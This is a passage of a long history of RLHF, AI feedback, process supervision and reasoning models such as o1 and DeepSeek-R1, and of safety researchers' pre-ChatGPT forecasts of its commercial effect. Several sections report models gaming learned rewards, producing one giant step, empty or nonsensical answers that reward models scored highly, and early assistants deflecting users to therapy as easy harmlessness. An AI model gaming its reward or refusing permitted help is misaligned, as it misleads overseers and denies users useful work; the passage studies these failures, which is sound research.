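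Raters preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the full GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time to plain GPT-3, 71% to GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt, and 73% to a model that had only had supervised fine-tuning, which is the most important baseline for RLHF. The preference formula converts these percentages to score gaps of about 1.7, 0.9 and 1.0. So a good prompt or training on example answers could achieve roughly half of InstructGPT's lead over plain GPT-3 with less effort, and human comparisons supplied the rest. This calculation is rough, since the percentages have margins of two to four points, but it is a better guide to what RLHF added than the famous comparison with the full GPT-3.

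The paper also reports the amount of computing used, in petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is the number of calculations a machine does in a day at a thousand trillion calculations a second.

| Training run | Petaflop/s-days | Share of GPT-3's pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 pre-training | 3,640 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| Human-feedback training | 60 | 1.6% |

The 1.6% is 60 divided by 3,640. It leaves out the contractors' wages, the separate training of the reward model and the failed runs, so the full cost was higher. Ouyang and colleagues say only that data collection and all the training runs together cost a fraction of what GPT-3 had. The method needed a large model to start from, but a company that had already paid for one could make it far more useful for a small additional sum, even if the true figure was several times 1.6%.

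The improvement was hard to see on the standard academic tests. Human-feedback training lowered GPT-3's scores on several of them, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. To reduce the losses, Ouyang and colleagues added a third term to the training objective that rewards the model for predicting pre-training text well. This recovered most of the lost performance, but InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests. A researcher who looked only at those tests would have concluded that the technique made the model slightly worse. But about 57% of customers' requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% were for the classification and question-answering tasks that such tests usually measure.

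InstructGPT was safer than GPT-3 in some ways but not others. When it had a source text to work from, it made up facts about half as often (21% against 41%). It produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, about the same amount without that request, and more when asked for toxic text. During training, the contractors put helpfulness to the user ahead of avoiding harm.

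The cost ratio dates from 2022. Training after the pre-training stage probably takes a far larger share of computing now, because teaching a model to reason at length, as OpenAI now does, is a much bigger undertaking than teaching GPT-3 to follow instructions.

### A tax on small models, a gain on large ones (April 2022)

A month later Anthropic published the largest of these experiments. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected about 162,000 comparisons and trained seven models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In some conversations workers asked for help and chose the more helpful reply. In others they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply, so that the reward model could learn what to avoid. During the last five weeks of collection, the team retrained the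 models roughly weekly and had workers talk to the new versions, which improved the results even when the total number of comparisons stayed the same.

Bai and colleagues measured the alignment tax with standard tests of knowledge, common sense and reading. Models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters did worse after human-feedback training. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better when given no worked examples, and about equally well when given a few. The pattern was the same on a coding test, even though the human feedback included hardly any code. Their answer to whether alignment training harms a large model's abilities was "an almost-categorical no".

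The gains on tests were modest. On coding, the untuned model did slightly better when given a couple of examples than the model trained with human feedback. The drop in small models' test scores may also be partly an artefact, because workers had almost always judged the largest model's replies, and a reward model trained on those judgments may misjudge a small model's clumsier writing. But the overall direction was favourable, and Bai and colleagues themselves concluded that companies would have little reason to release a model without this training.

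The helpfulness and harmlessness data conflicted. A reward model trained on only one kind did worse than chance on the other. At one stage, the assistants recommended therapy to anyone who expressed even slight displeasure, because refusing and deflecting are easy ways to be harmless. When workers judged helpfulness alone, they preferred models trained only to be helpful. About 118,000 of the 162,000 comparisons concerned helpfulness, so nearly three quarters of the labelling in this safety paper went toward making a better product. The two datasets were separate, so a joint project could in principle have shared one without the other.

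Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (December 2022) kept human comparisons for helpfulness but switched to AI feedback for harmlessness.

### When the evidence became strong

The InstructGPT paper of March 2022, published about nine months before ChatGPT, was the first strong evidence that human feedback had product value. There is a reasonable case for dating that evidence to September 2020, when Stiennon and colleagues showed that human feedback improved summaries more than a tenfold increase in model size did. By then, one could confidently predict that the technique would improve products, but there was little evidence of how much. Summarizing Reddit posts is a much narrower task than acting as a general assistant, and the raters had worked with the researchers closely enough to share their idea of a good summary.

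Ouyang and colleagues tested the method on requests from customers whose data they had kept out of training. They also hired a second group of raters, who had supplied no training data and had not taken the screening test, and this group preferred InstructGPT about as strongly as the first. The paper compares InstructGPT with a baseline of the same size and reports what the method cost. It argues that aligning existing models was a better use of money than training larger ones, "at least for our customers' natural language task distribution". After March 2022, an outsider who read the paper and believed it could see that the technique was commercially valuable. People inside OpenAI must have known earlier.

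### Reading small experiments as forecasts

These experiments were good at predicting the direction of the effect. Whenever researchers trained a language model on human choices and asked people to compare it with the original model, people preferred the trained one, at sizes from under a billion parameters to 175 billion. Raters also strongly preferred the copying summariser to the original GPT-2, but they had been rewarding the wrong thing. Sometimes the experiments also gave a relative size for the effect, such as "worth more than a tenfold increase in parameters", that held up or grew in later work.

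Small experiments can also get the direction of an effect wrong if they measure it with a standard test. In 2022, a laboratory that could afford only billion-parameter models would have measured an alignment tax, and might have told its lawyers that the technique made products worse. Bai and colleagues warned about this in a footnote. Ouyang and colleagues saw a similar reversal in truthfulness, with their smallest model slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size and their larger ones better. Anyone using a small pilot to judge a joint project should therefore run it at two or three model sizes and look at the trend.

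A reader of the six papers could have learned that human feedback worked well, but little about whether another technique worked better. The papers compare it with prompting, example answers and training on public collections of language tasks, all of which it beat in the InstructGPT tests, but none of them tests debate, its main rival within safety research.

The experiments could not measure demand. An 85% preference rate shows how often raters chose one answer over another, but not how much more the preferred answer was worth to them. It also doesn't measure interest among people who had never thought of asking a language model a question. Ouyang and colleagues had unusually realistic data, but for most of the project OpenAI was admitting customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees.

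## Experiments on AI feedback and step-by-step supervision

InstructGPT's computing costs did not include the human labor it required. Every comparison takes a worker's time, a change in the rules means collecting new comparisons, and workers can only judge what they understand. Safety researchers proposed remedies in late 2022. Anthropic used a model to do part of the judging, and DeepMind asked people to judge the steps of an answer (process supervision) as well as its conclusion. Both ideas contributed to commercial models within about two years. AI feedback was adopted in roughly the form its inventors had described, but process supervision was not.

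### A model that corrects itself

Yuntao Bai and others at Anthropic published *Constitutional AI* within weeks of ChatGPT's launch. They started with a model that RLHF had trained only to be helpful, so it would help with almost anything. When asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. The researchers then had the model criticise its answer, and it wrote that breaking into someone's network invades their privacy and may be illegal. When they asked it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, it advised against the idea.

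Anthropic ran this critique and rewrite four times for each request, drawing one of 16 written principles at random each time. It then fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and the largest models did about as well when told to rewrite without a critique first. Anthropic kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

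In the next stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful request, and a separate feedback model used one of the principles to choose the less harmful answer. The researchers also kept the probability behind each choice, so 60% counted as a slight preference. The rest of the procedure was ordinary RLHF, with a reward model trained on 182,831 of these AI comparisons about harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness.

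Crowdworkers then chatted with the finished models. At a given level of helpfulness, they found the constitutional models less harmful than models trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The constitutional models almost never dodged a question, whereas Anthropic's earlier assistant had often met sensitive topics with a stock refusal. Some of this advantage probably comes from a change in instructions. Anthropic told the new testers to prefer explained refusals to evasive ones, but the workers who produced the older labels had no such instruction and probably rewarded evasion. With too much training, the constitutional models became preachy or ended their replies with boilerplate reassurance that the user was valued.

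A reader could have seen the commercial appeal in Anthropic's stated motives. The researchers wanted to change a model's behaviour without collecting new labels each time, and to build an assistant that explains its refusals. Larger models were also better at identifying the better reply in 438 test comparisons, and the researchers took this trend to suggest that models above 52 billion parameters would compete with reward models trained on human choices.

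### AI labels against human labels

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google tested whether AI labels could replace human ones outright, which Anthropic had not done. They trained small versions of PaLM 2 with reward models built from either human labels or the labels of a larger PaLM 2, and had people judge the results.

| What people judged | Supervised fine-tuning only | Human feedback | AI feedback |
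|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: share preferred to the fine-tuned model's | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: share preferred to the fine-tuned model's | – | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: share of replies judged harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

The differences in the top two rows are within the margin of error, and in direct comparisons people liked the two kinds of model equally. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Even when the labeller was no bigger than the model being trained, people preferred the trained model's summaries to the fine-tuned model's 68% of the time. Adding AI labels to human labels did not improve the results.

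The order of two replies can sway an AI judge, so Lee and colleagues asked about every pair twice, with the order reversed, and averaged the results. Other biases are harder to average away. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as noisy but fairly unbiased and AI feedback as less noisy but more biased, so a flaw in the judge's principles passes consistently into the model. It also cites a 2024 study in which AI feedback made models more harmless but sometimes less correct. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, says AI feedback can match human feedback on summaries and dialogue but warns that an overconfident or biased judge can distort what the model learns.

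*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives the fullest account of AI feedback in a commercial model. To train the reward model for helpfulness, the company's researchers had an earlier DeepSeek model compare pairs of replies. It judged each pair four times, with the replies in random order. The researchers averaged the scores and kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. They also matched the lengths of winning and losing replies, because judges tend to favour longer answers. Anthropic had relied on human judges for helpfulness, which is what customers pay for, but two years later DeepSeek was using AI labels for it.

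The last stage of R1's training, which included this reward model, raised R1's score from 75.6 to 92.3 on ArenaHard, a test of how well a model answers users' requests. The gain probably overstates the improvement people would notice, because another AI model grades the test and DeepSeek's judge had used the same prompt format. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the final 400 of that stage's 1,700 training steps, since longer use could lead to reward hacking.

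Anthropic and OpenAI give fewer details in their 2026 documents, and outsiders cannot tell from them how much of the reward comes from AI judges.

### Why safety researchers wanted to reward reasoning

The argument for process supervision was more ambitious than the argument for AI feedback. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues made it at DeepMind in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), a few weeks before Anthropic's paper. If a company rewards an assistant for how satisfied its users are overall, the assistant may learn to nudge people towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action on its merits, the assistant is not rewarded for a later shift in their tastes, so training does not encourage one. A company could penalise such manipulation, but only when it can detect it.

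Uesato and colleagues also expected process supervision to favour reasoning that people can follow, which would make deception easier to notice. They acknowledged that it can require more human expertise. For example, a computer can optimise a chip layout using only measurements of power and area, but judging every design decision would take an expert.

Their experiment used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and a language model with 70 billion parameters. Annotators read the model's solutions and marked the first serious mistake, which produced 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. The researchers measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a correct answer was reached through a faulty step.

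The approaches had similar error rates on final answers. A model trained by reinforcement learning only on whether its answer was right got 23.5% of the problems wrong, and a model trained to imitate people's written solutions got 22.3% wrong. But among solutions that reached the correct answer, 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's contained a faulty step, compared with 11.4% of the imitation-trained model's. In one such solution, the model stated that there are two days in a day and still calculated the right number of face masks.

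Reward models shrank the gap. Unexpectedly, the one trained only on final answers agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with its own training labels only 77% of the time, probably because checking the steps was easier for it than working out the answer. The step labels made no measurable difference to the best final models. Whether the reward model was trained on final answers or on step labels, about 13% of the final model's answers were wrong, and under 4% of the correct ones rested on a faulty step.

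Two details in the paper look important now. Reinforcement learning on final answers alone nearly halved the model's error rate, from 41.5% when it was only prompted with examples to 23.5%. Uesato and colleagues also advised using outcome feedback wherever "a reliable and complete evaluation metric is available", and such metrics exist for mathematics and much of programming.

### Let's Verify Step by Step

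Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, with a stronger model, harder problems and about eighty times as many labels. Workers marked each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first mistake. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition-level problems from the MATH collection. The team mostly showed workers wrong solutions that the current reward model rated highly, because each contained at least one step the reward model had misjudged.

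The finished reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the estimates to score the solution. A solution with five steps at 0.95 each scores 0.77. A solution with four steps at 0.99 and one at 0.5 scores 0.48, so a single doubtful step can greatly lower the score.

To test its reward models, OpenAI had a model based on GPT-4 write up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, and each reward model picked one. The reward model trained with process supervision picked a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 problems held out of training. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it picked a correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

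The two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison with smaller models, using the large reward model in place of human labellers. Process supervision again did better. They attributed the DeepMind result to scale, because a little process supervision does about as well as a lot of outcome supervision. They thought process supervision had the advantage because its feedback is more precise. Most solutions to a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so being told that the answer is wrong adds little information unless the feedback also shows where the error occurred.

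They described the result as a negative alignment tax and hoped it would encourage companies to adopt the safer method. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which announced the work, said it was unknown whether the benefit would extend beyond mathematics. In a LessWrong thread about the announcement, one reader objected that the experiments only showed better capabilities and that the link to safety rested on an analogy. The objection is fair. Lightman later told TechCrunch, in remarks repeated in Gizbot's *ChatGPT Was a Happy Accident*, that the team had been trying to make models better at mathematical reasoning. A lawyer who relied on the paper's alignment section to classify the project would have been misled about at least half of its purpose.

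Lightman and colleagues deliberately used the reward model only to choose among finished solutions. They did not use it to train the model that wrote them, though they called reinforcement learning "a natural next step".

### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI took that step within sixteen months. Its *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1, a model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI released an early version in ChatGPT the same day. On the AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved an average of 74% of the problems with one attempt each, compared with 12% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-4o. OpenAI did not say in the announcement what the training had rewarded, but it reported that o1's score rose to 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts at each problem, which is close to how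 Lightman and colleagues had used their reward model. OpenAI may therefore have benefited more from process supervision than outsiders know.

DeepSeek published its recipe in January 2025. Its researchers took a large pre-trained model, skipped supervised fine-tuning, and trained it on mathematics, programming and logic problems with answers that a program could check. They called the result R1-Zero. For each problem the model wrote 16 solutions, and each one earned a reward *r* for a correct answer, plus a small formatting reward that the example below ignores. The training signal for a solution was

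*A* = (*r* − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are right and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right solution gets a normalized score of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the right solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem, so the method needs a starting model that sometimes succeeds. DeepSeek's early trials with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on the AIME, but trials with much larger models did.

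R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its solutions grew longer, and it began to write "wait" and rework earlier steps. Training for the commercial model, R1, added a small set of example answers, more reinforcement learning and the AI-judged helpfulness rewards. R1 scored 79.8%.

The DeepSeek-R1 paper supports the common account that process supervision disappointed, but with more qualifications than that account usually includes. DeepSeek tried process reward models early on and gave three reasons for dropping them. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is right, because AI labels may be poor and human labels do not scale. Third, a model trained against a learned reward model will "inevitably" exploit it, which forces retraining that uses a lot of resources. DeepSeek gave no figures for these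 attempts and said the failures do not prove that the approach cannot work. It also avoided learned reward models based on final answers for reasoning tasks, so its objection was partly to learned reward models in general.

DeepSeek also found that process reward models were good at ranking finished solutions, which is all that Lightman and colleagues had tested, so the two results are compatible. Choosing among finished solutions exploits a reward model's mistakes only to a limited extent, but reinforcement learning over thousands of steps trains a model to exploit them.

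Another possible reason is how Lightman and colleagues scored solutions. They multiplied together the probabilities that each step was correct, so a solution with an error got a low score even if the model later corrected it. Correcting its own errors was R1-Zero's most useful habit, and a reward based on the final answer doesn't penalize that.

Outcome rewards made reasoning less readable. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and DeepSeek fixed this in R1 by rewarding it for sticking to one language, which slightly lowered its performance. That drop is a small alignment tax in the ordinary sense. Readable reasoning has since become valuable for monitoring models, although OpenAI argued in the o1 announcement that this works only if developers don't train the reasoning to follow company policy or please users.

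### Attempts to rescue process rewards

Other researchers soon ran into DeepSeek's third problem. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), the process reward kept rising during training while the success rate peaked and then fell. In *Stop Summation* (2025), one way of calculating the reward penalised solutions with more steps, so the model learned to put its whole solution in one very long step. Other ways of calculating it led to solutions with no steps at all. Adding a reward for checkable final answers helped, but when the researchers doubled the weight of the process reward, the run collapsed after 365 training steps. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports similar failures, including empty or nonsensical answers that the reward model scored highly.

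Process reward models also struggle with unfamiliar problems. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that they typically fail on mathematics harder than GSM8K and MATH, and do worse than language models asked to criticise a solution step by step.

Some researchers kept working on process rewards. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, describes PRIME, a method that keeps updating the process reward model during training using only final-answer labels, so nobody has to label steps and the reward is harder to exploit. *VeriGate* (2026) argues that step-level feedback can speed up learning, but that relying on a learned process reward as the main signal is risky. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing the learned judge with a program that checks each step against fixed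 rules, which keeps step-by-step supervision but removes the part that models exploit. The dispute is mostly about whether process rewards can be a useful supplement, and none of these papers argues for returning to hundreds of thousands of human step labels as the main source of reward.

### Right about the area

Someone who read *Let's Verify Step by Step* in June 2023 might have predicted that supervising reasoning would be the next big commercial advance. They would have been right that reasoning would improve products but largely wrong about the technique, since the best-documented success rewarded answers without supervising the steps.

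They would probably have underestimated the size of the gain as well. DeepSeek tested R1 on MATH-500, the same 500 problems that Lightman and colleagues had held out. R1 got 97.3% right with one attempt per problem, while OpenAI's 78.2% in 2023 had required choosing among up to 1,860 attempts per problem. R1 started from a different and newer model, so the training method does not account for the whole difference. o1 arrived little more than a year after the 2023 paper, but a reader of that paper could not have known from it whether to expect one year or five.

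A better forecast was possible in principle, because the DeepMind paper had shown in 2022 that training on final answers worked and had described when to prefer it. But a forecaster would have had to notice that result in a paper mainly about faulty reasoning, and guess that training on final answers would become far more powerful with much larger models. People closer to the work were unsure too. In an interview with Sequoia Capital, an investment firm, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the company had been convinced that something in this direction would work, but that "the actual path to get here was never clear". Lightman said he had been less convinced than Brown at the start.

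The spread of AI feedback was much easier to predict than that of process supervision. By the end of 2022, companies knew that human comparisons were valuable and expensive, and Anthropic had shown that AI could supply some of them more cheaply, so a forecaster only had to expect that companies would want to save money. Predicting the effect of process supervision required guessing which of several untested training methods would work at a scale nobody had tried. If rival labs had pooled their budgets in 2023 to buy step labels, they would have paid for more of the kind of data OpenAI was already giving away, and DeepSeek would still have reached R1 without those labels.

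## Dated statements: what researchers expected before ChatGPT

A careful reader could have learned a good deal from the experiments, but few readers are that careful. The best evidence of what researchers expected is what they wrote before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Several researchers have since described their earlier plans and arguments. Those accounts fill gaps in the written record, but the researchers gave them after they knew how things had turned out.

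Ziegler, Stiennon and their colleagues correctly forecast the direction in their own papers, but they gave no figure or date for the commercial effect. Researchers who have just finished a project also tend to think it will be useful. Statements by people who had to defend this research to colleagues who might have thought it dangerous are better evidence.

### Cotra's case for useful models

The longest such defence is Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (March 2021). Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, and wrote in a personal capacity to find out whether other safety researchers would support a new line of work. By "narrowly superhuman" Cotra meant a model with the potential to outdo some group of people at one task. GPT-3, for example, probably contained enough information about symptoms and remedies to give better health advice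 than strangers on Reddit. But it was trained to continue text, so in practice it imitated a random internet user. Cotra wanted researchers to get the best advice the model was capable of, using supervisors with less medical knowledge than the model contained.

Cotra suggested practising through "sandwiching", in which the model's ability falls between those of two groups of people. Researchers might first train a coding model on feedback from expert software engineers, then try to match the result using only people who cannot code, perhaps by giving them AI assistants or splitting each problem into smaller questions. They could compare the two versions to see how close the non-experts had come. Cotra thought that example answers alone would not be enough for this and that RLHF would probably be necessary.

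Cotra also wrote that a project probably did not count unless it made the model "genuinely useful", and that ideally the result could become a product after some design and engineering. Cotra considered Stiennon and colleagues' work on summaries the nearest existing example. So by 2021, someone who wanted more of this type of safety research had clearly forecast in writing that it would make models more useful to customers.

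Cotra expected readers to find this suspiciously close to profit-seeking, but argued that companies would behave differently. They would look for the easiest profitable tasks, and would often find it cheaper to enlarge a model than to get more out of one of a given size. They would also rely on hand-written rules and product-specific tricks, as self-driving car companies did, because a clean and general technique is rarely the most profitable at the time.

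Companies do avoid needless difficulty, and a company selling a coding assistant wouldn't choose raters who can't code. But Cotra's point about size was already doubtful when she made it, given Stiennon and colleagues' results, and InstructGPT weakened it further a year later. Her point about generality turned out to be even weaker. Human feedback made money largely because it is general. The same method improves answers about recipes, contracts and code, so a company can sell one assistant for all of them.

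### What the pessimists objected to

Cotra circulated a draft, and in early March two researchers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, commented on it in detail. MIRI is among the groups most pessimistic about whether anyone will be able to control advanced AI. In its April newsletter, MIRI (2021) said the conversation touched on some of its more important views about alignment research.

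Yudkowsky and Hubinger were the most obvious people to warn that getting GPT-3 to give good medical advice would speed up AI, but they hardly mentioned it. Yudkowsky objected that nobody knew where in GPT-3 the medical knowledge was or how to make the model apply it, and that rewarding the model from outside would leave this as mysterious as before. Hubinger feared "a lot of useless product engineering", since good medical advice takes a great deal of work specific to medicine. He thought researchers would learn more about alignment by trying to make GPT-3 answer questions honestly. He was right that making a product takes a lot of ordinary engineering, but he saw this as a waste of the researchers' time rather than a benefit to their employers.

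The draft said that most MIRI researchers would probably consider this kind of work unpromising or harmful. Yudkowsky, one of the field's best-known pessimists, disputed that in 2021. He added that if a proposal looked as good as the summarisation paper, which led to InstructGPT, and Open Philanthropy was not funding it, he would approach other funders or possibly have MIRI pay for it directly. Cotra's published version describes his position as "cautious relative optimism". Asking the people most worried about AI which safety research was dangerous would therefore not have identified this project.

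Yudkowsky also said that 19 out of 20 bright ideas in machine learning don't work especially well. He was advising Cotra to ask for solutions to a problem instead of promoting one solution, but the ratio is a good reason to doubt anyone who claims to have known which technique would succeed.

Readers of the published post came closer to addressing the commercial effects. One predicted that projects judged entirely by human feedback would produce the most impressive demonstrations and might attract investors, because training a model's output to look good to human raters would also make it look good to investors. The commenter meant this as a criticism, since output can look good without being good. Still, twenty months before ChatGPT, the comment accurately described how human feedback could bring money into AI, though it gave no amount or date.

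### A hundred dollars for every dollar

Cotra did try to estimate the size of the effect, by asking how much extra investment the research would have to attract before it did more to speed up AI than to make AI safe. Spending on AI as a whole was then tens of billions of dollars a year, about a hundred times what went into the kind of alignment work Cotra was proposing. Write *A* for the larger sum and *a* for the smaller. One more dollar raises alignment spending by a fraction 1/*a*. To raise AI spending by the same fraction, that dollar would have to draw in

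*A* / *a* ≈ 100 dollars

of other people's money. With $30 billion and $300 million, for instance, an extra $3 million for alignment would be a 1% increase, and it would have to attract $300 million to AI in general to match that. Cotra thought this unlikely, since investors were already excited, laboratories were already trying to excite them further, and some of the new researchers would only be taking the place of others who would have done similar work for profit. Getting a hundredfold return is hard even for people who are trying.

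The argument is sound for a typical project, but a few projects may account for nearly all of the effect. Suppose, borrowing Yudkowsky's ratio, that 19 projects in 20 attract no investment and the last attracts $2,000 for every dollar spent on it. The average is then $100 per dollar spent, yet someone who predicted that any one project would attract no investment would be right 95% of the time. A lawyer who reviews a single joint project has the same difficulty, because a commercial effect can be unlikely and still have a large expected size.

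Cotra recognized part of this, conceding that an exciting demonstration is much more likely to spur investment than a written argument. This made Cotra somewhat less enthusiastic, "largely out of deference to others". One of those others wrote the note that added the post to LessWrong's recommended list. That person was not persuaded by the spending argument and wrote that the safety community's past actions had an outsized impact of about 100 to 1, but gave no calculation for the figure. Still, the two were publicly disagreeing about the right quantity more than a year before ChatGPT.

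Whether the hundredfold threshold was passed depends on how much of the later investment one attributes to human feedback, and informed estimates of that share still differ greatly.

Cotra was more specific about timing. Cotra wrote that if Christiano had not led the summarisation work out of concern about long-term risk, it was reasonably likely that nobody would have produced a human-feedback paper of similar scale and quality for another year or so. In the exchange with Hubinger, Cotra guessed that without a push from the safety community, work on aligning narrowly superhuman models would be delayed by a couple more years. These estimates are consistent with the evidence from LaMDA, GopherCite and Sparrow. They concern research papers, though, and Cotra did not say when human feedback would start to earn money.

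A commenter from OpenAI wrote that the post described something similar to what OpenAI was already doing, "largely thanks to Paul's influence", meaning Christiano's. This is a little evidence, from an insider writing at the time with no blame to avoid, that one safety researcher had made a large difference to what the company worked on.

### After InstructGPT

Forecasts became easier to make, and blunter, after OpenAI published InstructGPT. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a short undated note written soon afterwards and hosted on an MIT Media Lab alumni site, predicts that the work will be "a big deal" because even people who care only about capabilities should be interested in matching GPT-3 with a much smaller model. The note also suggests a study to separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the preference data. Such a study would have helped anyone deciding which of the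 two a joint project could safely share.

In a LessWrong discussion from about the spring of 2022, one participant worried that RLHF "should basically be thought of as capabilities research". The participant argued that large companies would adopt it anyway, because their products would embarrass them otherwise. In their view, safety researchers who developed it early were helping those companies reach the market sooner and freeing their staff to work on other capabilities. The participant thought it would be better to leave human feedback to the companies and study the problems it wouldn't solve, but was tentative and said they hadn't thought about it much.

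Another participant denied that InstructGPT was more aligned than GPT-3. The participant argued that it was simply more capable at many tasks, and that any AI company now had an easy way to train away embarrassing behaviour without addressing the underlying problem. Christiano replied that InstructGPT was more often trying to do what its user wanted, to the extent that it was trying to do anything, which is what Christiano means by alignment. They disagreed over the definition of alignment, which makes instruction following hard to classify, and neither persuaded the other.

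Christiano agreed that the research had led companies to adopt RLHF more quickly than they otherwise would have, but counted this as a success because more ambitious methods build on RLHF and its failures would be worth studying. Months before ChatGPT, then, both sides agreed that human feedback made products better and that safety researchers had sped up its adoption. They disagreed about whether that was good, and nobody said how many customers it would bring or when.

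This is less impressive as foresight than Cotra's post or the replies to it, because the participants had already seen InstructGPT's results.

### What Christiano and Habryka remembered

Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* appeared in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT, and much of the history it gives is recorded nowhere else. Christiano first wrote about the approach in 2015. After joining OpenAI in 2017, Christiano considered using simulated feedback, as the translation researchers did that year, but Dario Amodei, then Christiano's manager, argued that real human judgements would be more convincing. The first results were better than expected. Christiano then planned to finish a version for language models by mid-2018 and a prototype of a more advanced method by about the end of that year. Christiano estimated that both schedules were too optimistic by a factor of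 about 2.5. The language-model paper came out in September 2019.

That is the only forecast of timing in this history that anyone can check against a date. It came from Christiano, who directed the work and was best placed to predict its timing. An outside lawyer trying to predict when a rival's research would become a product would have had much less information.

Christiano's larger error was about which technique would matter. Human feedback was supposed to be the first step towards methods that help people judge work they could not judge unaided, such as debate or breaking a hard question into easier ones. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017 with the same plan, to start with RLHF and go beyond it using debate. Christiano expected these methods to start working in interesting ways on models about the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI sold. He was wrong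 by "about 2 orders of magnitude", as the methods needed models roughly a hundred times larger. In 2018, OpenAI's safety researchers might well not have chosen RLHF as the idea that deserved the most attention, though it was the one customers ended up paying for.

They might have missed another one too. In the same discussion, Christiano said that the strongest case against safety researchers' influence is that they helped train large language models, and that the case based on RLHF is weaker. Amodei has since confirmed a colleague's recollection that OpenAI's safety team did the company's research on scaling, which studied how models improve as they grow, partly because the team thought forecasting AI trends would get people to take safety seriously. A reviewer screening that team's projects for capability externalities would probably have worried most about human feedback and least about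 forecasting, which sounds harmless.

The main dissent came from Oliver Habryka, who replied to Christiano's post that he had been arguing with people for two years that RLHF was "pushing on commercialization bottlenecks". He said this had been the main point of disagreement about the value of the research. If his recollection is accurate, Habryka correctly predicted in early 2021, before the InstructGPT results were published, that RLHF would help commercialization and that the effect would be larger than his opponents expected.

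Habryka also recalled Christiano replying at the time that if RLHF really removed a commercial bottleneck, more people who cared only about capabilities would already be working on it, and since they weren't, it probably didn't. Cotra's post relies on a version of this argument, which is respectable. It is strong in a market with hundreds of informed competitors, where somebody is bound to have tried any profitable idea. But only a handful of companies could have tried human feedback on a large model, so their failure to pursue it was much weaker evidence that it had little commercial value.

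Habryka added that he might be misremembering the details, and that some of the exchanges had been online and could be checked. The 2022 discussion makes his memory more believable, because it shows that people were making this kind of argument before ChatGPT, but it does not show who made it in 2021 or how large an effect anyone had in mind. Christiano's answer did not address the claim that he had underestimated the effect, and in the post he still thought RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". Two of the people who had followed the subject most closely still disagreed about the size of the effect after ChatGPT came out, so it is hard to fault anyone for failing to predict it.

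Nearly all of these statements come from one small community on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Its members were arguing about the risks of advanced AI, so they had reason to ask whether human feedback would speed up its development, but little reason to estimate revenue. The managers who ran OpenAI's paid service and their counterparts at Google did have reason to, but people in those jobs don't usually publish forecasts that competitors could read. OpenAI saw how customers reacted to early InstructGPT models before it published the paper, but whatever its staff concluded about price and demand stayed inside the company. Outsiders may never learn what the best-informed people expected unless a court orders a company to hand over its internal documents, for example in an antitrust case.

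## The launch of ChatGPT as a missed forecast

Some of what OpenAI's staff expected, mostly about the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, has since become public through interviews, magazine reporting and a trial in 2026. Developers had been paying to use closely related models for much of that year, so the people who made ChatGPT knew the model well, and their guesses can be compared with what the public did.

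### Ten months of modest notice

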